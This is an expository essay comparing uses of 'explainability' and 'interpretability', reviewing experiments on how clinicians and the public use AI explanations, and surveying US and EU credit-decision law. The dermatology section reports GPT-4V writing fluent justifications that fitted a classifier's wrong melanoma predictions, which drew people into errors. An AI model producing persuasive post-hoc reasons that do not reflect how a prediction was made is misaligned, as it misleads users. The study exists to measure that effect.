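Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use "interpretability" to mean almost the reverse of what NIST means by it. Barez and colleagues, for example, use it for what NIST calls explainability. *Clarifying Model Transparency* (2025) similarly uses it for understanding how a model works as a whole, such as how an image classifier turns raw pixels, layer by layer, into the name of a digit.

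This choice of word makes sense because researchers who trace a computation through a network find patterns of activity without labels and have to work out what each one represents. They are interpreting in the sense of assigning meaning to parts of the model, which is different from working out what the output means for someone's decision. If a neural network had produced the 8.3%, a perfectly labelled graph of its computation could still leave out the side effects of antibiotics.

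The table compares these usages. Only some of them include a word for what an output means for a decision.

| Usage | Name for how the system produced the output | Name for what the output means for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, Molnar, Mumuni and Mumuni | Either word | None |
| Rudin | Interpretability if people can read the model, explainability if they need a second one | None |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability if the model makes sense by itself, explainability if it does something to clarify its workings | None |
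| Saeed and Omlin | Explainability | Interpretability, but only of an explanation |
| Palacio and colleagues | Explanation | Interpretation, but only of an explanation |
| Innani and colleagues | Interpretability or explainability | Causability, but only of an explanation |
| Fayaz and colleagues | Explainability | Interpretation |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Interpretability | None |
| NIST and Broniatowski | Explainability | Interpretability |

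The gaps in the last column probably reflect these researchers' aims. Most of them wanted to understand black boxes, so they needed names for different kinds of access to a model. Broniatowski started instead from the psychology of decisions.

### What people in the field mean by the words

Definitions in papers may not match what people say at work. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from industry and five from universities, all with experience of explaining systems that process human language. The researchers asked each person to define the two words and say how they differ.

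Ten of the 15 people connected explainability with a model's outputs, and one of them described it as explaining a decision "regardless of the model's inner workings". Ten connected interpretability with the model's internals, including how training changes the weights. Seven said the words are interchangeable. Only eight did not, so at least two people in each group of ten must have given a word a particular meaning while also treating the two words as interchangeable.

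Most of these answers conflict with NIST's usage in the same way. The typical interviewee thought explainability was about why a model made a particular prediction and interpretability was about how the model works in general. Broniatowski would call both explainability. None of the themes that Dhaini and colleagues list under either word is about what to do with an output.

Interviewees from industry used simpler and more consistent terms than the academics. This suggests that the confusion comes partly from research, where each new survey can introduce another definition. But the sample is small, and Dhaini and colleagues had approached 94 experts to get it, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. They report that most interviewees wanted common definitions, then use "explainability" for both notions in the rest of the paper.

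Medical reviews from 2026 contradict each other more directly. In *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) use interpretability for a model's built-in transparency and explainability for extra information about its decisions. *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery* uses interpretability for how a model is structured and operates, and explainability for why it made a specific prediction. Fayaz and colleagues use explainability for revealing a model's internal logic. So a doctor who read the throat model's weights would be studying its interpretability according to the first two reviews, but its explainability according to the third.

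Ebraheem and colleagues also report an older definition, by Linardatos and colleagues, that is the reverse of their own. Explainability there concerns a model's internal logic, and interpretability is the broader notion, so a model can be interpretable without being explainable. *Explainability in transformer-based models* assigns direct cause and effect to interpretability and distinguishes it from the "deeper, often abstract, reasoning" behind a decision. A SHAP score would be hard to classify under this distinction.

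Some authors don't try to distinguish the words. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* reviewed 33 papers, and 29 of them discussed transparency, explainability or a related notion. Those 29 papers didn't clearly separate these notions, and used them all to express an ethical concern about practitioners and patients.

### Should anyone fix the terms?

People who want agreed definitions argue that nobody can test whether a requirement is met without knowing what it requires. Saeed and Omlin ask how researchers could show that a new method explains models better if they have no satisfactory definition of interpretability. Innani and colleagues say the ambiguity makes it harder to decide how much evidence of explainability is enough for a regulator to approve a product.

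Suppose a hospital orders an "interpretable" system for throat infections. One supplier delivers the logistic regression, with a screen that shows only "8.3%". Another delivers a neural network with a screen that shows sound advice about when to prescribe. The first system is interpretable only in Rudin's sense, and the second only in NIST's. Both suppliers could claim to have met the order, and the hospital would have no agreed test for checking their claims.

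Palacio and colleagues point to a neighbouring field where this kind of vagueness caused problems. Adversarial attacks are tiny changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences without first agreeing on what counted as an attack or how much the attacker knew about the model, and other researchers quickly broke many of these defences. Researchers in the field now try to state these assumptions.

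Unclear terms also let an answer to one question pass for an answer to the other. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accuses some "XAI apologists" of using the ambiguity to remain "strategically flexible" when critics challenge them. For example, a supplier whose SHAP scores misdescribe a network could say that the scores are only meant to help users. If users then complain that they don't know what to do with the scores, the supplier could say that the scores describe the model. But the paper offers only provisional definitions and doesn't try to settle usage for anyone else.

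Earlier attempts to settle the usage of "explainability" and "interpretability" have mostly added more definitions. Saeed and Omlin found three conflicting definitions and proposed a fourth. In October 2026, Zhong, writing in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent and traced many of the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines. Official guidance may not settle it either. Ebraheem and colleagues cite NIST's guidance on explainable systems but define interpretability differently from NIST.

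Other researchers doubt that even an agreed definition would help much. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* argues that neither notion makes sense without an audience, a purpose and a context. Sokol and Vogt recommend asking "Explainable to whom and in what situation?" before choosing a method. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, uses a version of Rudin's pair but says that both notions serve the same purpose, to help people anticipate what a model will do and recognise how it might fail.

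In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the assumption that machine learning has an important black-box problem. She argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few features, amounts to interpretability. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified or nondiscriminatory decision, and that they can often achieve that in other ways. For example, a bank can check for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions across groups of applicants, without interpreting the model. If the bank treats interpretability as the goal, it may overlook such solutions.

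Babic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would ask whether a system is justifiable, meaning roughly whether the benefits and harms of using it are ethically acceptable. Nobody fully understands how paracetamol works, but people trust it because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. Understanding can also reduce trust. For example, they imagine a transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

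The sports car example also shows a gap in their argument. People who could read the algorithm would find the flaw at once, while people who could only compare outcomes would have to think of sorting patients by car. In the pneumonia project, too, the danger to asthmatic patients became apparent only when someone read the rules. Krishnan could answer that reading the rules was just a means to the researchers' goal of safe treatment. That is true, but the researchers found the danger by reading the rules, so they needed some way to ask for that ability.

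The two sides are closer than they seem on how to write a requirement. A hospital needs only the people who will build and test its system to agree on a word. Innani and colleagues attach a question and a standard of evidence to each of their seven terms, so a reader who dislikes the terms can still use the questions. A definition without a clear question is less reliable, as the ambiguous "why" in NIST's framework shows.

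The hospital could therefore leave both words out of its order and instead ask the supplier to show how each sign changed the estimate, and to tell the doctor the probability above which an antibiotic would do more good than harm for a patient like this one. The supplier that gave only "8.3%" would then have to add that threshold, and the supplier with the neural network would have to show how each sign changed its estimate.

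## What experiments show about people given each kind of answer

A hospital that asks its supplier for both answers assumes that doctors can tell them apart and will make better decisions with them. Researchers have tested the first assumption with questionnaires and parts of the second with experiments in which people make a decision with and without a model's help.

### Do users notice the difference?

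Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020), in *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning Systems*, asked people to try software that builds machine learning models automatically. Four teams of developers had each made such a system, which let users load a dataset, explore it, build a model and reach a decision. Some users knew a subject such as botany or counter-terrorism, and others were data scientists. The researchers recruited 86 people, but only 43 completed a test.

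These 43 users then rated how much they agreed with many statements about the system. Many of the statements came in a positive and a negative version, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each pair, which left 39 composite items. They then used factor analysis to find which items had correlated ratings.

Factor analysis finds groups of answers that rise and fall together across people. If pupils who do well in maths also tend to do well in physics, and pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in history, the analysis would suggest two underlying factors. The researcher chooses names for them, such as "science" and "humanities". Each item gets a loading on each factor, a number usually between −1 and 1 that is further from zero the more closely the item follows the factor.

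The 39 items formed four groups, which together accounted for 60% of the variation in the answers.

| Factor | Share of variation | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 38% | "The system provided me with new insight" |
| Interpretability | 12% | "The system's results make sense to me" |
| Explainability | 5% | "The system allowed me to see how it made predictions" |
| Visualization | 5% | "The system's visualizations helped me to understand the task at hand" |

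The result fits Broniatowski's distinction, since items about making sense of results mostly separated from items about how the system produced them. But the evidence is weak, because the survey had only 43 people for 39 items, and factors from so small a sample can easily change when someone repeats the survey. Gleaves and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

The explainability factor is especially weak. Its highest loading was 0.54, for the item "I can explain the reasoning behind the predictions the model made", but that item loaded more strongly on interpretability (0.64). Only two items loaded on explainability alone. Another item, about whether the model helped users understand individual predictions, sounds like explainability but was grouped under discovery. The small share of 5% is less of a problem, because it depends on how many items the researchers included on each subject,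 and most were about new insights, questions and data.

The interpretability and explainability factors were also somewhat correlated. Gleaves and colleagues infer from this that a few users could work out what the output meant from knowing how the system operated, and that most could not. A correlation between two sets of ratings can't establish that, because users who liked a system may have rated it higher on everything.

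If explainability and interpretability are distinct, different factors should predict how users rate each. Users who did better on tests of mathematics and of resisting intuitive wrong answers gave higher interpretability ratings, while no measured factor significantly predicted explainability ratings. But this analysis covered only 38 people, too few to rule out that the same skills affect both.

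Gleaves and Broniatowski reused the most consistent items with the online workers in their 2024 misinformation study. Six statements measured interpretability and six measured explainability. People answered consistently within each set, and the two scores were again correlated. Unlike interpretability ratings, explainability ratings were not significantly related to mathematical skill or confidence once the researchers accounted for the other traits. Workers who found the tool interpretable were also better at telling coordinated links from uncoordinated ones. But the discovery ratings gave similar results, so the benefit may not be specific to interpretability.

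All these ratings measure how well people *think* they understand a system. In the 2024 study, workers who reported more experience in data science rated the tool higher on almost every scale but did worse on the maths test. A doctor could feel sure of what 8.3% means and be wrong. To find out whether an answer is useful, researchers have to look at what people do with it.

### How far clinicians follow advice

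*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the two questions as they arise in a clinic. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about patients described in short written cases, then decided again after seeing a system's advice. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the forms so that practice would not favour one of them.

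They measured how much the advice changed each decision, using a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − system's estimate)

If a surgeon plans to order 4 units of blood, the system recommends 2, and the surgeon settles on 3, the weight of advice is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or 0.5. A surgeon who ignored the system would score 0, and one who switched to 2 units would score 1. The table shows the averages, with those for all 63 clinicians calculated from the subgroup figures.

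| Group | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 63 clinicians** | **0.50** | **0.61** | **0.73** |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents (doctors in training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

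On average, clinicians moved halfway towards the system's estimate when they saw only the result, and almost three quarters of the way when they saw all the information. Faculty were the most sceptical of a bare result, but with all the information they followed the advice as much as residents did. The differences among fellows and in surgical departments weren't statistically significant. There were only 11 faculty members and 9 fellows, so the contrasts between groups could be due to chance.

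Clinicians also found the fuller displays easier to use. On a standard 100-point usability scale, the three forms scored 60, 69 and 73. Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order.

The experiment can't establish whether doctors respond better to being told what a prediction means than to being told how it was produced. Clinicians who saw the clinical interpretation also saw the SHAP scores, so the interpretation's effect alone is unknown. The SHAP scores raised the average weight of advice by 0.11 and the interpretation raised it by a further 0.12, so the two additions had about the same effect. Any extra material might have made the advice more convincing. The researchers also call the interpretation a "clinical explanation". If it mainly put the SHAP scores into medical language, it still partly explained how the system reached its result.

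The format may matter as well. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1 among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the simpler method more. But when the researchers accounted for whether the explanation was text or a chart, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart. Much of the apparent preference for the simpler method was therefore a preference for text. Clinicians who see a SHAP chart and then a written clinical account may be responding to the written format.

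A higher weight of advice doesn't mean a better decision either. If the patient in the example needed 4 units, the surgeon who ignored the system was right, but the one who made the dangerous mistake of switching to 2 units would get the perfect score. The researchers set out to compare acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, and a system that gave bad advice persuasively could do well on all four.

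Interviews show more clearly what clinicians find missing. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, staff who treat heart disease strongly supported SHAP once someone had explained how to read it. One clinician liked that the most important factor was the one they "would have guessed at first glance". This is a risky reason to trust a model, because a display can match a doctor's expectations even when the prediction is wrong. The staff also recommended adding lines for normal or threshold values. SHAP scores show which measurement moved the prediction, but not whether that measurement is worrying.

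### Sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

The next three experiments compared people's answers with the truth, which makes it possible to separate good reliance on a model from bad. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one junior doctor in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus by eye from an ultrasound image of its head. Clinicians normally measure the head and other structures, so the participants were well qualified but not trained for this exact task.

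Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw an explanation as well in the third. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that resembled parts of the new one. It was fairly faithful to the model, which does work by comparing images this way. The four comparisons shown covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

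The model's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. With the explanations, it fell to 14.3, but this further change could have been due to chance. Weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which wasn't significant either, and trust in the model did not increase. Participants' willingness to use machine learning for this task in their own clinics fell over the course of the study, from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

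Results varied widely between people. In the third stage, two participants cut their average error by a further 7.1 days, while another's rose by 4.6. One whose error rose by 4.4 days said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Another felt that proof of the model's accuracy would be explanation enough. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand predicted who would. Because there were only ten participants and the explanations always came last, some of this variation may reflect practice or luck.

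Nicolson and colleagues also sorted each decision by whether relying on the model was justified:

- **Appropriate reliance:** the person moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or did not move towards it when it was further away.
- **Over-reliance:** the person moved towards an estimate that was worse than their own.
- **Under-reliance:** the person did not move towards an estimate that was better than their own.

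Participants relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its predictions. In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although research on AI in medicine often warns about over-reliance.

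### Radiologists reading a model's reasons

An explanation did seem to help in a larger experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description, and asked for a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

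Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Neither the single diagnosis nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI.

Part of the chain of thought's advantage may come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as how it presented them. It was right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought, 75% with a single diagnosis, and 65% with a list, counting only the first item. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They point out that this check removes the cases where the advice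 made the most difference, but the effect of the explanation itself is still uncertain.

The researchers also counted how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis. "Sound" and "flawed" in the table refer to the text that came with it.

| Format | Followed when diagnosis right (text sound / flawed) | Followed when diagnosis wrong (text sound / flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
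| List of five | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the chain of thought helped because doctors could check the reasoning and catch mistakes. The figures support this when the chain of thought is compared with the list, whose top diagnosis radiologists often followed when it was wrong. But radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with either the chain of thought or a single diagnosis. The chain of thought did better than the single diagnosis mainly because radiologists were more willing to accept its correct diagnoses, even when the reasoning was flawed. Each percentage for wrong advice comes from only a handful of cases, which differ between formats, so small differences mean little.

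It is also unclear which question a chain of thought answers. Radiologists read it as a medical justification for a diagnosis, and they could judge that justification without knowing whether it described how GPT-4 reached the diagnosis. None of the three formats was designed to show doctors how serious the disease would be or what to do about it.

### Persuasive text about skin lesions

Medical-sounding reasons are more dangerous for readers who can't check them. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). The figures here come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main results for that version.

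The members of the public looked at 12 photos of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, a harmless mole. They judged each photo with and without AI. The researchers chose the photos so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heatmap of the regions that had influenced the prediction, similar photos with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V.

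With AI, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

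Each of these explanations increased both the gains in the first column and the losses in the second, whereas an explanation that helped people judge the AI would increase the gains and reduce the losses. People followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, and the difference was statistically significant. People who read a written explanation of a wrong prediction also became worse at knowing when to be confident.

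A separate image classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so the text wasn't an account of how the classifier had reached its prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour in terms that fitted melanoma. It rarely invented signs, but it often relied on faint or ambiguous ones. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about fluent justifications, and it doesn't show that a faithful account in plain language would mislead people as much. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound more confident.

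Even so, the written text produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the text would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that wrong advice did more harm than right advice did good, and that the overall result was positive because the team had been able to train very good models.

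But average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Someone who takes a harmless mole for melanoma may make a needless appointment, whereas someone who misses a melanoma may lose the chance of early treatment. Most of the improvement with AI came from people recognising harmless moles. Whether that makes a display worth using depends on how serious each mistake is, as the action threshold does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two diagnoses may not reflect how people judge whether a mark on their skin needs medical attention. The experiment didn't test whether any of the displays helped with that decision, which is the one a person at home has to make.

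### Are doctors immune?

The physicians had a harder task because they had to name up to three diagnoses for each photo without a list to choose from. Without AI, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, that rose by 21.5 percentage points. The bare prediction raised it most, by 25.8 points, and the written explanation least, by 17.7, although that difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays.

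Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. This is plausible because a doctor can check a written reason against what they know, while a member of the public may lack the knowledge to do so. But accuracy can't fall much among people who are right only about one time in nine. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but their score would not have changed.

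The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, which partly answers this. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and a larger share of them were "deferential", the researchers' term for people who were right only on photos where the AI was right. But each person saw only two or three photos on which the AI was wrong, so someone who found those photos hard would count as deferential without having followed the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among the public, their accuracy without AI was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else.

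The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who recognizes that a diagnosis may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, so this could improve care even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

The order of the diagnoses also mattered. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw the AI's first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is easy to arrange and doesn't depend on which explanation the system gives.

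### Testing the two answers separately

None of these experiments varied the two answers separately. To do that with the throat model, researchers would need to show the 8.3% to four groups of doctors. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the weights and signs, the third would also see the thresholds of 20% for an otherwise healthy patient and 5% for one with weak immunity, and the fourth would see everything. The researchers would then count how often each group made the right decision.

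The choice of patients would also affect the result. For a patient with weak immunity, only the thresholds should help. If the model had learned something misleading, as the pneumonia model did about asthma, the weights should help, and the thresholds might do harm by making a bad prediction easier to act on. An experiment with only one of these kinds of patient would be biased towards one answer.

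The 2024 misinformation study included two of the four groups. Everyone read how the tool calculated its scores, and some also read what the scores meant. Those who read both were modestly better at telling the links apart, which is some evidence that knowing how a score is calculated isn't enough to use it. But no group read only what the scores meant, so Gleaves and Broniatowski couldn't tell whether reading about the calculation helped.

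Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of wording a summary. People chose between two options, such as two apartments, by uncovering facts one at a time and taking notes. An AI assistant summarised the notes as a gist for one group and in detail for another, while a third group had no assistant. In a preliminary experiment with 54 people, the assistant improved accuracy, most clearly when important facts came up in random order, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary. People given the detailed summary seemed more likely to go on collecting facts for too long, though this could be chance. A gist may therefore save effort without improving the choice. The assistant summarised people's own notes rather than a prediction, so the experiment didn't test explanations.

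In 2025 Broniatowski and colleagues presented a plan for a study that would come closer. It would test medical students, residents and senior doctors on decisions about antibiotics, using two of the models built from the Singapore hospital's records. One group would see no model. The others would read about either a logistic regression or a decision tree, and would get the exact details, the gist from a computer scientist's point of view, or the gist from a clinician's. Each person would then judge eight invented patients, one for each combination of whether the guidelines, an experienced physician and the model would withhold antibiotics.

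This mix of cases is a strength because it can show whether doctors follow the model when they have good reason not to. The researchers expect experienced doctors to rely on gist and be less influenced by the model's output, while people with a poorer grasp of the gist defer to it even when it is wrong. But they also plan to treat agreement with the model as a sign that it is interpretable and explainable. A doctor may disagree with the model because they understand what its prediction means, so the researchers will have to separate justified agreement from deference.

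No group in the plan reads both the computer scientist's gist and the clinician's, so the researchers could compare the two but not test whether they work better together. At the time of the 2025 presentation, they still had to finish the cases and the questionnaire and run a pilot. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published any results.

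## What laws and regulators ask for

Laws in the United States and the European Union already give people rights to certain information about decisions that computer systems make or influence, though experiments have not yet shown whether it helps people more to know how a prediction was produced or what it means. Most of these laws don't mention explainability or interpretability, so we have to infer from their wording and purpose which of the two questions each one requires someone to answer.

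### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to know why a lender turned them down. The details are in Regulation B, which a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), administers and officially interprets. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

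This duty concerns how the lender reached its decision, because whether a stated reason is correct depends on what the lender's system did. But the duty covers only a small part of that process. A lender need not describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

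Broniatowski's rejected tenant had no rental history. Regulation B covers lenders, not landlords, so suppose the same person applies for a loan. The lender uses a scoring system, invented for this example, that awards points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 60.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental history | 0 | 14 | 11 |
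| Debt relative to income | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Record of paying on time | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| **Total** | **45** | **61** | **68** |

The lender could send the applicant the complete rules for awarding points, which are this system's equivalent of a list of coefficients. The applicant could then recalculate their score of 45 but wouldn't know which factors hurt it most. They got fewer points for time in their job than for debt, but debt hurt their score more because other applicants get many more points for it.

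To select the principal reasons, a lender must compare the applicant with others, and the CFPB accepts at least two comparisons. Compared with applicants who barely passed, this applicant is furthest behind on rental history (14 points), followed by debt (5 points). Compared with all applicants, debt comes first (13 points) and rental history second (11 points). The SHAP scores for the throat model also depended on the choice of comparison. A notice naming both factors would be accurate under either method. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but it doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal one, and it doubts that more than four would help.

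Neither the rules nor the reasons are advice. Suppose one year of rent payments earns 8 points and three years earn 16, while paying off a $4,000 credit card would raise an applicant's debt points from 15 to 31. Either three years of rent or paying off the card would bring the total to 61. An applicant who reads "no rental history" at the top of the notice might spend three years building one, when they could have had the loan as soon as they paid off the card.

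Regulation B doesn't require the lender to give advice such as "Pay off your credit card". This advice is more useful than either reason, but it wouldn't be an adequate substitute for them because it omits the missing rental history. Broniatowski cites the Act as one of several laws that require "explanations or interpretations", but doesn't specify which one it requires. He treats "no rental history" as an interpretation, but under Regulation B it serves as an explanation because it has to match what the system scored.

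Lenders often combine several systems, and the CFPB requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the one the applicant failed. If the applicant fails an automated score, the reasons must be factors in that score. If the applicant passes and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Listing the factors that lowered someone's credit score isn't enough, because that doesn't explain the lender's decision.

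### What remains of the guidance

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders' duty to give reasons for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault, in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, summarises the circular as saying that the duty still applied to lenders that used AI in any part of a decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the proper use of sample forms for giving such reasons.

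Withdrawing the circular didn't change the regulation. The official interpretation still requires lenders to give the actual reasons and contains no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender that uses a neural network therefore has the same duty as one that uses a points table, though no circular now states this.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a policy could count as discrimination if it affected groups unequally, even unintentionally. A bank can still look for discrimination by comparing its decisions across groups, as Krishnan suggests, but unequal effects alone no longer support a claim under this regulation. Applicants who suspect unfair treatment will probably have to rely more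 on the reasons they receive.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework in November 2026 to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

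Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons, but an applicant who is told "no rental history" can't check whether the model used that factor.

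From 1 January 2027, Colorado will instead require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The data alone don't show how the system weighed them or what the applicant should do. But a tenant who had paid rent for years could use them to discover that the payments were missing from their record.

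### "The logic involved" in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many kinds of automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives the person concerned a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for them. The first phrase concerns how the system reaches a result, while the second is closer to what the result means, although it covers what may happen to the person rather than what they should do.

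Broniatowski quoted a different passage, recital 71, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision". Recitals help judges interpret an EU law but don't create rights by themselves, and lawyers disputed for years whether this right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that Article 15 grants it.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused to give a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't afford it. The firm told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her, and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. It refused to tell her more because its method was a trade secret.

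An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the firm should give CK her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the firm would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated in the same way in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how.

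The invented lender's complete rules would probably fail this standard, while a sentence such as "with three years of rent payments you would have scored 61 and received the loan" might pass. That sentence is advice, but it is also an explanation, because whether it is true depends on how the system works.

The court compared translations of the GDPR and found that some stress how useful the information is and others how important it is. The English word "meaningful" can imply that the information is understandable and has some value. The judges treated these senses as complementary. An explanation would therefore be inadequate if nobody could understand it or if it misdescribed the system.

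According to the court, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The information they need for that can differ from what they need to decide what to do next. The expert's examples of CK's data included her date of birth, sex and address. If she learned that she would have passed had she been a man, she couldn't use that to improve her score, but she would have a strong argument that the decision was unfair.

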